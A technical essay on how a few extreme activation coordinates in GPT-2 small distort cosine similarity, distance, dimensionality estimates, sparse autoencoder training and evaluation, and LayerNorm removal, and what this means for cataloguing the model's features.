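A few coordinates can contribute far more to cosine similarity than all the others combined. Suppose two token vectors have independent random values with mean 0 and variance 1 in 765 coordinates, and both have the value 20 in the other three. Those three coordinates add 3 × 400 = 1,200 to the dot product, and the rest add about 0. The squared length of each vector is about 765 + 1,200 = 1,965, so the expected cosine is 1,200/1,965, or about 0.61. Without the three coordinates, it is 0, give or take 0.04. If the shared value were 5, the expected cosine would be only 0.09, and at 50 it would be 0.91.

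GPT-2 is close to this example. Timkey and van Schijndel passed 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia through the model in passages of 128 tokens and drew their random pairs from those tokens. They also removed the coordinates that contributed most to cosine similarity, recomputed every cosine, and correlated the new values with the old. The square of that correlation, $r^2$, is the share of the variation in the original similarities that the remaining coordinates account for. They did the same for Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, but removed the coordinates with the highest variance.

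| Hidden state | Anisotropy | Share from the largest contributor | Share from the largest three | $r^2$ for cosine without three coordinates | $r^2$ for distance without three coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.484 | 5% | 16% | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 0.626 | 32% | 64% | 0.888 | 0.975 |
| 2 | 0.612 | 32% | 67% | 0.899 | 0.783 |
| 3 | 0.589 | 29% | 70% | 0.849 | 0.257 |
| 4 | 0.549 | 30% | 72% | 0.775 | 0.200 |
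| 5 | 0.517 | 32% | 73% | 0.719 | 0.159 |
| 6 | 0.485 | 35% | 74% | 0.684 | 0.090 |
| 7 | 0.466 | 37% | 72% | 0.713 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 0.461 | 38% | 67% | 0.797 | 0.007 |
| 9 | 0.466 | 36% | 71% | 0.490 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.498 | 33% | 79% | 0.428 | 0.022 |
| 11 | 0.640 | 28% | 81% | 0.352 | 0.974 |
| 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 0.232 | 0.333 |

In hidden state 11, the anisotropy is 0.640, and three coordinates contribute about 27% of it each. In hidden state 12, the anisotropy is 0.885, and a single coordinate contributes 76% of it. Random pairs of embeddings (hidden state 0) already have a similarity of 0.484, but the top three coordinates contribute only 16% of it, so the similarity is spread over many coordinates. This is consistent with the token table, where a whole group of coordinates has a mean far from zero.

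The $r^2$ figures may describe the removal of five coordinates instead of three. The published tables have a column for each, and the two columns match to the last decimal in all four transformer models, so one is probably a copy of the other.

For comparison, Timkey and van Schijndel measured two older models that store one fixed vector for each word. Both models had an anisotropy of 0.13 or less, and no coordinate contributed more than about 11% of it.

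### A shifted mean and a high variance

A coordinate can distort cosine similarity in two ways. Suppose first that it has a large value that is the same for every token. In the example above, if $c$ is the cosine that two vectors have in the other 765 coordinates, their full cosine is about

$$0.61 + 0.39\,c$$

Every pair now has a higher cosine similarity, and the differences between pairs shrink to 39% of their original size, but the order of the pairs doesn't change. A pair with $c = 0.3$ now has a cosine of 0.73, and a pair with $c = 0.1$ has 0.65. Anisotropy is high, but the cosine still depends on the whole vector.

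Now suppose one coordinate is 30 for half the tokens and −30 for the other half, and no other coordinate stands out. Two tokens with the same sign in that coordinate have a cosine of about 0.54, and two with opposite signs have one of about −0.54. The average cosine is 0, so it shows no anisotropy. But the cosine between two tokens depends mostly on whether their signs match in that coordinate, and the other 767 coordinates change it by only a few hundredths.

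In GPT-2, three coordinates supply about 70% of the anisotropy from hidden state 2 to hidden state 8. Since $r^2$ stays between 0.68 and 0.90 without them, they mainly raise every similarity at these depths. From hidden state 9 onwards, $r^2$ drops below 0.5, and the three coordinates increasingly determine which tokens look alike.

In hidden state 12, one coordinate supplies most of the average similarity, but mostly other coordinates scramble the ranking of pairs. The largest contributor supplies 76% of the average, yet removing it alone leaves an $r^2$ of 0.819, so it mostly adds the same amount to every pair. Removing the next two as well lowers $r^2$ to 0.232, even though they supply only about a fifth of the average.

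Raw cosine similarity in the last layers of GPT-2 therefore depends mostly on three coordinates, whose values vary with things like word frequency and punctuation. Hiding any one of them in a late layer barely changes the model's predictions, so they affect the cosine far more than they affect the predictions.

### The first position and Euclidean distance

Almost none of this anisotropy comes from the massive activations at the first position. In passages of 128 tokens, both tokens in a random pair are at the first position only about once in 16,000 pairs. The averages in the table therefore describe ordinary positions, where the three coordinates have moderate offsets.

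Simple arithmetic is enough to explain the cosine of over 0.99 between first-position vectors in hidden states 2 to 11. If both vectors have 3,000 at coordinate 447 and unrelated values with a standard deviation of 3 elsewhere, their cosine is

$$\frac{3000^2}{3000^2 + 767 \times 3^2} \approx 0.999$$

If the value were 1,000 instead of 3,000, the cosine similarity would still be 0.993. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proves a general version of this for image models: when two vectors share one very large coordinate, their cosine similarity approaches 1 as that coordinate grows.

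Timkey and van Schijndel give an average of 0.623 for tokens at other positions, which cannot come from the same calculation as the table. The anisotropy in the table averages only about 0.53 over hidden states 2 to 11, and first-position tokens are too rare to account for the difference. This discrepancy is too small to remove the contrast with 0.99.

Euclidean distance reacts to the extreme values quite differently. The squared distance is

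$$\|u - v\|^2 = \sum_{d=1}^{768} (u_d - v_d)^2$$

so a value that both vectors share cancels out. A shifted mean has no effect at all on distance, and only variance matters. The massive activations give coordinates 138, 378 and 447 an enormous variance, since the first token of each passage is thousands of units away from the others.

About 1.6% of random pairs contain exactly one first-position token. If the distance within such a pair is about 3,000 and all other distances are about 100, with a spread of 20, these pairs account for 99.7% of the variance in the distances. Differences in distance then mostly reflect whether exactly one of the two tokens came first in its passage, rather than how similar the tokens are in other respects.

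This probably explains the last column of the table. Removing the single coordinate with the highest variance leaves an $r^2$ of about 0.99 in the middle layers, because the other two still mark the first position. Once all three are removed, the distances are almost unrelated to the original ones. The fall in $r^2$ from 0.783 to 0.257 between hidden states 2 and 3 also fits this explanation, because block 2 lies between those states and Dial placed the jump of coordinate 447 there. Hidden state 11 is an exception, with an $r^2$ of 0.974. The first position still has its extreme values there, so something outside the three coordinates must also separate the pairs, but the published figures don't show what.

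### How the distortion misled earlier work

Anisotropy makes raw cosines hard to interpret, so Ethayarajh corrected for it. One measure in that study is self-similarity, the average cosine between the vectors of one word in different sentences, such as "dog" in "A panda dog is running on the road" and in "A dog is trying to get bacon off his back." A high value means the model represents the word in much the same way across sentences. Ethayarajh corrected this measure by subtracting the average cosine between random words in the same layer.

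Subtracting the baseline removes what the large coordinates add to the cosine, but it doesn't undo how much they shrink the contribution of the other coordinates. In the example with three coordinates at 20, a word whose vectors have a cosine of 0.5 in the other 765 coordinates gets a self-similarity of about 0.81. Subtracting the baseline of 0.61 leaves 0.2 instead of 0.5. The corrected value can never exceed 1 minus the baseline. If random words in the last layer have a cosine of 0.99, no word can have a corrected self-similarity above 0.01, however stable its vectors are.

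Ethayarajh reported that GPT-2's last layer is almost maximally context-specific, with corrected self-similarity close to zero, and that words in the same sentence are no more alike in GPT-2 than random words. When Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the analysis without the five coordinates that contributed most to cosine similarity, self-similarity was consistently high in every layer of every model they tested, and anisotropy never exceeded 0.25. The model's representations do preserve word identity, but three to five coordinates had obscured this in the cosine similarities.

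### Four remedies, judged against human ratings

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether corrected similarity measures agree better with people's judgements. They used four sets of word pairs, 4,577 pairs in all, that people had rated for similarity or relatedness. For each word, they averaged the model's vectors over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. They then measured how closely the model's ranking of the pairs matched the human ranking, for the raw vectors and after each of four corrections.

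| Remedy | What it does | Needs statistics from a text sample | Result in GPT-2's last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the mean | shifts each coordinate so that its average is 0 | yes | no substantial gain |
| All-but-the-top | subtracts the mean, then deletes the seven directions with the most variance | yes | about as poor as the raw vectors |
| Ranking | replaces each value by its rank within its own vector | no | clear gain |
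| Standardizing | subtracts the mean and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation | yes | clear gain |

Subtracting the mean helped in most of the models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, a language model from 2019. The coordinates that dominate those layers have exceptionally high variance, which subtracting the mean doesn't change. The subtraction lowered average similarity, as expected, but one to three coordinates still determined which pairs came out as similar.

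All-but-the-top, a method Mu and Viswanath proposed in 2018 for fixed word vectors, should also deal with the variance. It deletes the top principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It worked in most layers, but it gave no significant improvement in GPT-2's last layer, however many components were deleted. The reason is unclear.

Ranking replaces each value in a vector with its rank within that vector. The largest of the 768 values becomes 768 and the next largest 767, whether the top value is 30 or 3,000. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement between two such lists, and a coordinate at the top of both adds about 0.004 to it. Three such coordinates add about 0.012, compared with 0.61 for the three coordinates in the example above. Ranking improved agreement with people in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardizing did.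 This may be because ranking keeps the rogue coordinates, which are at the top or bottom of almost every list, and the smaller offsets of many other coordinates, which make the rankings of any two tokens somewhat alike.

Standardizing was the most successful of the four. It improved on the raw vectors everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. It helped even in the last layer of GPT-2, where the two corrections based on the mean failed. It addresses both distortions by removing the shift and giving every coordinate the same variance.

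With standardized vectors, the late layers matched human ratings as well as the middle layers, and sometimes better. Earlier studies had found little or no correlation between human ratings and the final layers of GPT-2 and similar models, and some researchers took this to mean that these layers lose general meaning as they specialize in prediction. These results suggest that the late layers still encode general meaning, but raw cosine similarity doesn't capture it.

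The result of standardizing depends on the sample, a weakness that could not be seen in the ratings. Suppose the sample is made up of 128-token passages, including their first positions. Coordinate 447 is about 3,000 in one vector out of 128, which gives it a standard deviation of about 260. After standardizing, its value is about 11 in each first-position vector and near −0.1 in each ordinary vector. Any information in coordinate 447 about ordinary words shrinks to almost nothing. Computing the mean and standard deviation without the first positions avoids this.

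Averaging a word's vectors over many sentences causes a related problem. If a word starts 1 in 20 of the sentences it appears in, those sentences alone add about 150 to coordinate 447 of its average vector in the middle layers. The raw similarity of two words would then depend heavily on how often each starts a sentence.

### How many dimensions GPT-2 seems to use

A popular measure of how much of its space a model uses also depends on variance. It is the number of principal components needed to cover a given share of the variance in a large set of hidden states. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, computed this number for models of many sizes, using the hidden states of English nouns, verbs and adjectives in complete sentences.

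| Model | Coordinates | Components for 50%, 70% and 90% of the variance: first layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 37, 152, 402 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 3 |
| GPT-2 large | 1,280 | 24, 172, 583 | 1, 1, 1 | 95, 284, 726 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 113, 340, 838 | 1, 1, 1 | 118, 356, 914 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 373, 789, 1,722 | 240, 727, 2,051 | 35, 187, 1,119 |

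In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, one direction accounts for more than 90% of the variance. This share overstates how much of the model's information about a word lies along that direction. Li and Subramani found the same concentration of variance in Pythia and Qwen2.5, and noticed that it coincides with very large activations. These reach about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while activations in Llama-3-8B stay around 30 to 40.

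The first position can produce such a collapse without any change at the others. Suppose that it makes up a fraction $p$ of the sample and lies at a distance $D$ from the average of the other vectors, and that those vectors have a total variance of $V$. The share of the variance along the line between them is then about

$$\frac{p(1-p)D^2}{p(1-p)D^2 + V}$$

With $D = 3{,}000$ and $V = 100^2$, this is 87% for passages of 128 tokens and 47% for passages of 1,024 tokens. The number of dimensions that GPT-2 "uses" therefore depends on the length of the test passages, which is unrelated to how the model represents words.

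Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a similar result that needs no assumption about the other vectors. Put the hidden states of one text into a table with one row per position. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first row, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and $\theta_i$ the angle between row $i$ and the first row. Then the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the table, which measures how much of it a single direction can capture, satisfies

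$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \ge 1} \|x_i\|^2 \cos^2\theta_i$$

The bound holds because its right-hand side is the sum of the rows' squared projections onto the direction of the first row, and $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest such sum for any direction. Dividing by the total, $M + R$, gives the minimum share of the table's squared length that one direction must capture. With a first vector of length 3,000 and 127 others of length 100, that share is at least 87.6%, even if all the others are at right angles to the first.

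They tested the bound on Pythia 410M, where it was almost exact in the layers with massive activations. In LLaMA3 8B, they deleted what the first MLP adds at the starting token. That token's vector then had about the same length as the others, and the attention sink did not form. The entropy of the singular values, which is low when one direction dominates, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

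They conclude that models compress their representations and discard redundant information in the middle layers, and they offer this as a reason why middle layers work best for comparing texts. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it applies to a table that includes the first row, and one row can make a table nearly one-dimensional even when the others vary freely.

Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that one component holds about 97% of the variance in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, but only 3% when the first position is excluded. In Qwen-2.5-7B, one component still held 99.7% without the first position. GPT-2 also has a component with about 97% of the variance in its middle layer. It probably behaves like Llama, since its massive activations occur only at the starting token. If so, its ordinary tokens are not compressed onto one direction,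 and the collapse in the table above comes mostly from words that opened a sentence.

The 97% figure for Llama seems to conflict with the count by Li and Subramani, who needed 240 components to reach 50% in the same model. The choice of tokens probably explains the difference. Llama's tokenizer normally puts a marker token before every text, so the first position never holds a word. Li and Subramani recorded only words and would have missed the extreme vector there. GPT-2's tokenizer adds no marker, so the first word of each sentence is at the first position.

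The extreme values at the first position are gone by GPT-2 small's final layer, so they can't explain why one component still covers 70% of the variance there and three cover 90%. This concentration matches the exceptionally high variance Timkey and van Schijndel found in a few coordinates of that layer, and it doesn't appear in the two larger GPT-2 models in the table. Li and Subramani trained small neural networks to recover a word's base form (such as "walk" from "walked") from its hidden state. The accuracy in GPT-2 small was 0.71 three quarters of the way through the model and 0.075 in the final layer, compared with 0.55 and 0.57 in the final layers of GPT-2 large and XL. The final layer of GPT-2 small may lack this information, or a few huge coordinates may have kept the small networks from learning from the rest. Repeating the test on standardized vectors would distinguish these explanations.

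### What researchers do in 2026

Recent studies handle extreme values differently depending on where they occur in the model. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) represents each word by the average of its token vectors, leaving out position 0. In an early version that included position 0, almost any two words, even random pairs, had a cosine of about 1.000. Averaging doesn't shrink a value of 3,000 enough to prevent this. Over ten tokens it becomes 300, and if the other coordinates are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 3 before averaging, the cosine of two such averages is still about 0.99. The study also uses a measure that depends only on which vectors are each other's nearest neighbours, so no single large number can set the scale.

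*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compares the directions for negation in different languages. In two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, one coordinate with massive activations inflated the average cosines between these directions to 0.960 and 0.965, making it seem that the models represent negation the same way in every language. The study therefore sets that coordinate to zero before computing any cosine for a Gemma model. In the Qwen and Llama models it examined, removing the largest coordinate changed the average by at most 0.002.

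Removing such a coordinate can also raise the similarity. In one comparison, the average rose from 0.540 to 0.642 because the coordinate was large for some languages and small for others, which had pushed their vectors in different directions. An outlier can therefore make vectors look more or less alike than they are, and a moderate average such as 0.54 is not evidence that a model is free of this distortion.

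## How attempts to catalogue GPT-2 small treat the anomalies

Most attempts to list what GPT-2 small represents use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a learned list much longer than 768. Researchers call the entries in the list latents and hope that each one matches a single feature of the model. For a hidden state $x$, the network computes

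$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b$$

where $z$ holds one number per latent, the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the directions, and $b$ is a constant vector. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so most latents are off for any given token. Training minimizes the average over many tokens of

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_m |z_m|$$

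Training on the squared error makes the reconstruction more accurate, and the penalty keeps the number of active latents low. The tokens come from ordinary text, so they include those at the first position unless the researchers exclude them.

### What a squared error does with one very long vector

In the earlier example, a 128-token passage has a first vector of length 3,000 and other vectors of length 100. Before training has found any useful directions, the squared error at each position is roughly the vector's squared length, so the first token accounts for 88% of the error that training is meant to reduce.

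This imbalance is temporary because the first vector is nearly the same in every text. A single latent with a nearly fixed value removes most of the error, and the other latents can then represent ordinary tokens. The distortion of the usual quality measure, the share of variance explained, lasts longer. The first position alone can account for about 87% of the variance in passages of this length, so an autoencoder that reproduced only this vector and learned nothing about any other token would score about 87%.

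Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, released one autoencoder with about 25,000 latents for each of hidden states 0 to 11. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing such latents, lists a passage length of 128 tokens for the autoencoder at hidden state 2. Bloom's list of training settings does not include rescaling the vectors or excluding the first position.

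Bloom reports that the autoencoder for hidden state 8 explains 92.6% of the variance, with 65 latents active on a typical token. Replacing the real hidden state with the reconstruction raises GPT-2 small's loss from 3.3 to 3.45. If the 92.6% came from pooling all tokens into one ratio, the round numbers above would imply that the autoencoder explains only about 40% of the variance at ordinary positions. Such a poor reconstruction would probably raise the loss by more than 0.15. The score may instead be an average of separate ratios for each token, which would give the first position a weight of only 1 in 128. The two methods can give very different scores for the same autoencoder, so a figure for variance explained is hard to interpret without its formula.

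The post contains another hint that long vectors affected training. Bloom credits Georg Lang with pointing out that the squared error grows with the square of a vector's length, while the penalty on latents grows only in proportion to the length. Bloom applied this to later layers, where vectors are longer and so the pressure to use few latents is weaker. By the same reasoning, the pressure is weakest at the first position, where the vector is 30 times as long as the others and has 900 times the squared error but only 30 times the penalty.

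Bloom also initialized $b$ at the geometric median of the hidden states, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. After training, $b$ was closer to this point than to the mean. The first position may be part of the reason, because it adds about 23 (3,000/128) to the mean of coordinate 447 but hardly moves the geometric median.

### Giving every position the same length

OpenAI's 2024 autoencoders for GPT-2 small avoid the problem by rescaling. Before training, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* centers each hidden state by subtracting the mean of its 768 numbers, then scales the result to length 1. The first position then counts only as much as any other token in the 64-token passages used. The paper describes this reduced weight as one of the main effects of the rescaling.

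| Work | Where in GPT-2 small | Scaling | Effect on the first position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | hidden states 0 to 11 | none listed | keeps its full length |
| OpenAI's suite | mainly after block 8 | each vector to length 1 | same weight as any token |
| *Adaptive Sparse Allocation* | layer 6 | each vector to length 1 | same weight as any token |
| *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* | after block 8 | one number for all vectors | stays far longer than the others |

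*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) copies OpenAI's scaling and passage length. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts one fixed mean vector and divides by one fixed number, which preserves the ratios between positions. Its autoencoder keeps the largest latent activations across each batch, with an average of 32 per token. If the batch includes first positions, their long vectors could activate more than 32 latents each.

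Even when vectors are scaled to equal length, the first position is unusually easy to reconstruct. If coordinate 447 is 3,000 and the other coordinates have a standard deviation of 3, the others contribute less than 0.1% of the vector's squared length. An autoencoder that gave the same output for every first position would have almost no error there, but it would lose all the vector's information about the first token.

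This may explain an apparently contradictory result in the OpenAI paper. When reconstructions replaced the real hidden states, predictions worsened more at the first position than elsewhere, although the relative error was lowest there. This happened only in the layers where the first vector is very long. The paper interprets the long vector as mainly serving attention from later tokens. On that view, the last blocks cancel the extreme values, and the prediction of the second token then depends on the small remainder, which the autoencoder reproduced badly.

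### The latent for the first position

OpenAI's team examined the most frequently active latents in several autoencoders trained on the same layer in different ways. In each autoencoder, the third most frequently active latent was for the first position. Its large values occurred only at the first token and usually fell between 14.6 and 14.8 in the autoencoder's own units, a range of little more than 1%. Such a narrow range is expected if the underlying vector hardly changes between texts.

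However, the latent is active on about 30% of tokens, and most of those activations are small values at later positions with no apparent meaning. The team suspects interference, in which ordinary vectors happen to point slightly towards the first-position direction. They also found another latent pointing almost exactly the opposite way, which seems to cancel the unwanted activations, and they suspect the pair arose because training failed to find a better solution. The two most active latents also track position. One grows stronger later in the passage, and the other grows stronger towards the start, except at the first position.

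A direction is a better unit for the list than a single coordinate. The paper estimated what share of the model's next-token scores was affected by deleting one latent or one coordinate of the residual stream. The average was 10 to 14% for latents and 60% for coordinates, close to the 64% expected of a random direction. The paper does not single out coordinates 138, 378 and 447. A latent for the first position would cover all three at once, as the computation does.

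### Scores that start from zero

Some reports measure an autoencoder against zero ablation, where the model receives zeros in place of the real activations. The score is the share of the lost performance that the reconstruction restores:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

*Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, an interim report, says that autoencoders for attention layer outputs often recover more than 80% of the loss on this scale.

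Using zeros as the baseline inflates the scores because zeroing also removes constants that the model depends on. In GPT-2 small, clamping three coordinates adds 4.5 to the loss. Suppose that zeroing the whole residual stream raised the loss from 3.3 to 10.8, the loss of uniform guessing. An autoencoder that left the loss at 4.8 would still score 80%, although perplexity would be about 4.5 times as high as the original model's. In the OpenAI paper, the largest autoencoder for GPT-4 scores 98.2% by this measure, but the resulting loss matches that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation.

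### Describing a head that is usually at rest

On ordinary text, the average attention pattern of GPT-2 small's induction heads shows almost nothing but the sink at the first position. A catalogue of attention heads based on averages would describe many heads in the middle blocks as "attends to the first position", which does not distinguish them from one another.

A catalogue based on the examples that activate a head most strongly has the opposite fault. It would correctly record that head 5.1 is an induction head, but not how strong a match must be to draw attention away from the first position. A full description of a head therefore needs to include the pattern it responds to, the attention score a match must exceed, and what the head writes when no match exceeds it.

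The ablation method also determines whether the first position appears in a circuit, the set of components that together perform one task. Replacing the hidden state with a single vector averaged over all 128 positions sets coordinate 447 to about 23 everywhere. This erases the extreme value at the first position and creates a large outlier at every other position. Averaging over texts separately for each position avoids both errors and leaves the first position almost unchanged.

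Activation patching, another common method, copies a hidden state from one prompt into a run on a different prompt. Baroni and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small with 480 prompts of equal length in which only names, places and objects varied. If the hidden state at the first position, the attention sink, is nearly identical in both prompts, copying it changes almost nothing. Patching can therefore miss the first position's role in a circuit even when every head in the circuit depends on it.

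### Removing LayerNorm

LayerNorm makes any list of parts harder to use, because the effect of each part depends on the length of the whole vector. To avoid this, Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced the standard deviation in each of GPT-2 small's LayerNorms with a fixed number. The other steps are linear, so they can be merged into neighbouring weights.

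Fixing every divisor at once destroyed the model. Heimersheim therefore fixed one at a time and continued training in between, starting with the LayerNorms before the MLPs, then those that feed queries and keys, then those that feed values, and finally the one at the end of the model.

The first position needed its own divisor. With the round numbers used earlier, if the divisor were 3, which suits ordinary tokens, the heads would receive coordinate 447 as 1,000 instead of 27.7. Heimersheim computed a separate constant for the first position and for the marker between documents, and removed these special cases at the end of the procedure. For the heads to receive their usual input after that, coordinate 447 would have to shrink from 3,000 to about 83, or the weights that read it would have to shrink by the same factor.

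A year later, Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They used a single constant for all positions, relying instead on their penalty for differences in size between positions. They applied this penalty only at the final LayerNorm.

| GPT-2 small, loss on OpenWebText | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heimersheim, about 590 million tokens | 3.095 | 2.966 | 3.000 |
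| Baroni and colleagues, about 157 million tokens | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |

Compared fairly, with a model that had the same extra training, removing LayerNorm raises the loss by 0.03 to 0.07. Heimersheim estimated that a gap of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking a model from 117 million parameters to 93 million. Longer training did not close the gap in the later study.

Without LayerNorm, the vector at the first position loses its extreme length, but most of the sink remains. Baroni and colleagues measured the length in GPT-2 Medium and do not state which size of model they used for the sink. A catalogue of the modified model would not have to explain a vector length in the thousands, but it would still have to explain why so many heads attend to the first position.

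Removing LayerNorm also makes some parts of a catalogue exact. Researchers often estimate a head's direct effect on the next-token scores by holding the final LayerNorm's divisor at its recorded value. This estimate differed from the true direct effect by 49% of that effect's average size in the original GPT-2 small, and by zero in the version without LayerNorm. Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, more accurate.

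However, a list of the modified model's parts may not describe the original. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues tested three neurons in the last MLP that regulate how confident the predictions are. Replacing each neuron's input with its average raised the loss in the original but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm, which was also overconfident. Heimersheim had already left open whether findings would carry over to the original, and proposed studying the simpler model in its own right.

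Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, fade out all the LayerNorms inside the blocks together and keep only the final one. As a gate $g$ falls from 1 to 0, each layer moves from ordinary normalization to multiplication by a fixed number $c$. In the version for RMSNorm, with equal gains, their formula for that number reduces to

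$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|h\|^2 / r(h)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|h\|^2\big]}, \qquad r(h) = \frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt{768}}$$

where the averages run over hidden states $h$. Squared lengths dominate both averages, so long vectors count heavily. If ordinary vectors have a length of 100, $c$ is 0.28 without the first position. Including one vector of length 3,000 per 1,024 tokens lowers it to 0.15, which would nearly halve the input to every layer at ordinary positions when the gate starts to close. Separate treatment of the first position, as in Heimersheim's procedure, would prevent this.

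### An entry in the list or a parameter of the model

A catalogue could list the extreme values as an ordinary feature. The model depends on them, and much of the circuit is known, from the position embedding through the early MLPs to the query biases and key matrices of later heads. If they are a feature, separately trained autoencoders should keep finding the same one, and deleting it should do widespread damage. The latent that OpenAI repeatedly found fits the first prediction. Li's clamp of the three coordinates fits the second, although it also removed their values at ordinary positions.

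On the opposing view, the extreme activations are effectively parameters. A feature is useful in a catalogue because it is present in some texts and absent in others, whereas the first position's vector is almost the same in every text. One could therefore average each head's key $k_0$ and value $v_0$ for the first position over texts and store them as constants. Only the weight $A_{i0}$ that a head gives to the stored value would still depend on the text, through the attending position and the tokens competing for its attention. This resembles the extra key and value that Sun and colleagues gave each head when they trained a GPT-2 without massive activations.

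If this view is right, replacing the real first position with the stored constants should barely change predictions at all later positions. The closest published test is on LLaMA2-7B, where fixing the massive activations at their averages did no harm. Heimersheim's separate divisor is weaker support, since it shows only that the length of the first vector can be constant while the model is being retrained. For GPT-2 small, replacing $k_0$ and $v_0$ with their averages in every head would test the view directly and take little compute.

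Listing the first-position latent among features for names or repeated phrases might mislead readers into looking for a meaning in the texts that activate it. Those texts would share nothing except that the strongly activated token comes first. A set of autoencoders for every hidden state would probably also list the same constant at each depth, as if it were a separate discovery each time.

Storing the extreme values as constants leaves out how the model produces them. A reader could not predict from the constants that swapping the positional signals of the first two positions moves the sink to the second. The constants also omit the information that the first vector retains about its own token, which the model needs to predict the second token. And they cover only one row of the hidden state. At ordinary positions, coordinate 138 carries information about word frequency that varies from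 token to token, so the catalogue still needs an entry for that coordinate.

Dropping the first position is worse than either option, even though it looks much like storing it as a constant. Gurnee and colleagues' neuron 3594 in a retrained GPT-2 Medium acts on a head by changing how strongly the attending position's query matches $k_0$. Suppose a head gives the first position 0.97 of its attention, and such a neuron lowers that position's score by 2, after the division by 8. The first position's share falls to 0.81, and the contribution of all other positions grows about sixfold. In a list without $k_0$, the neuron would seem to have no connection to the head. Enumerative safety depends on claims that a given feature plays no part in a given computation, and here such a claim would be false.
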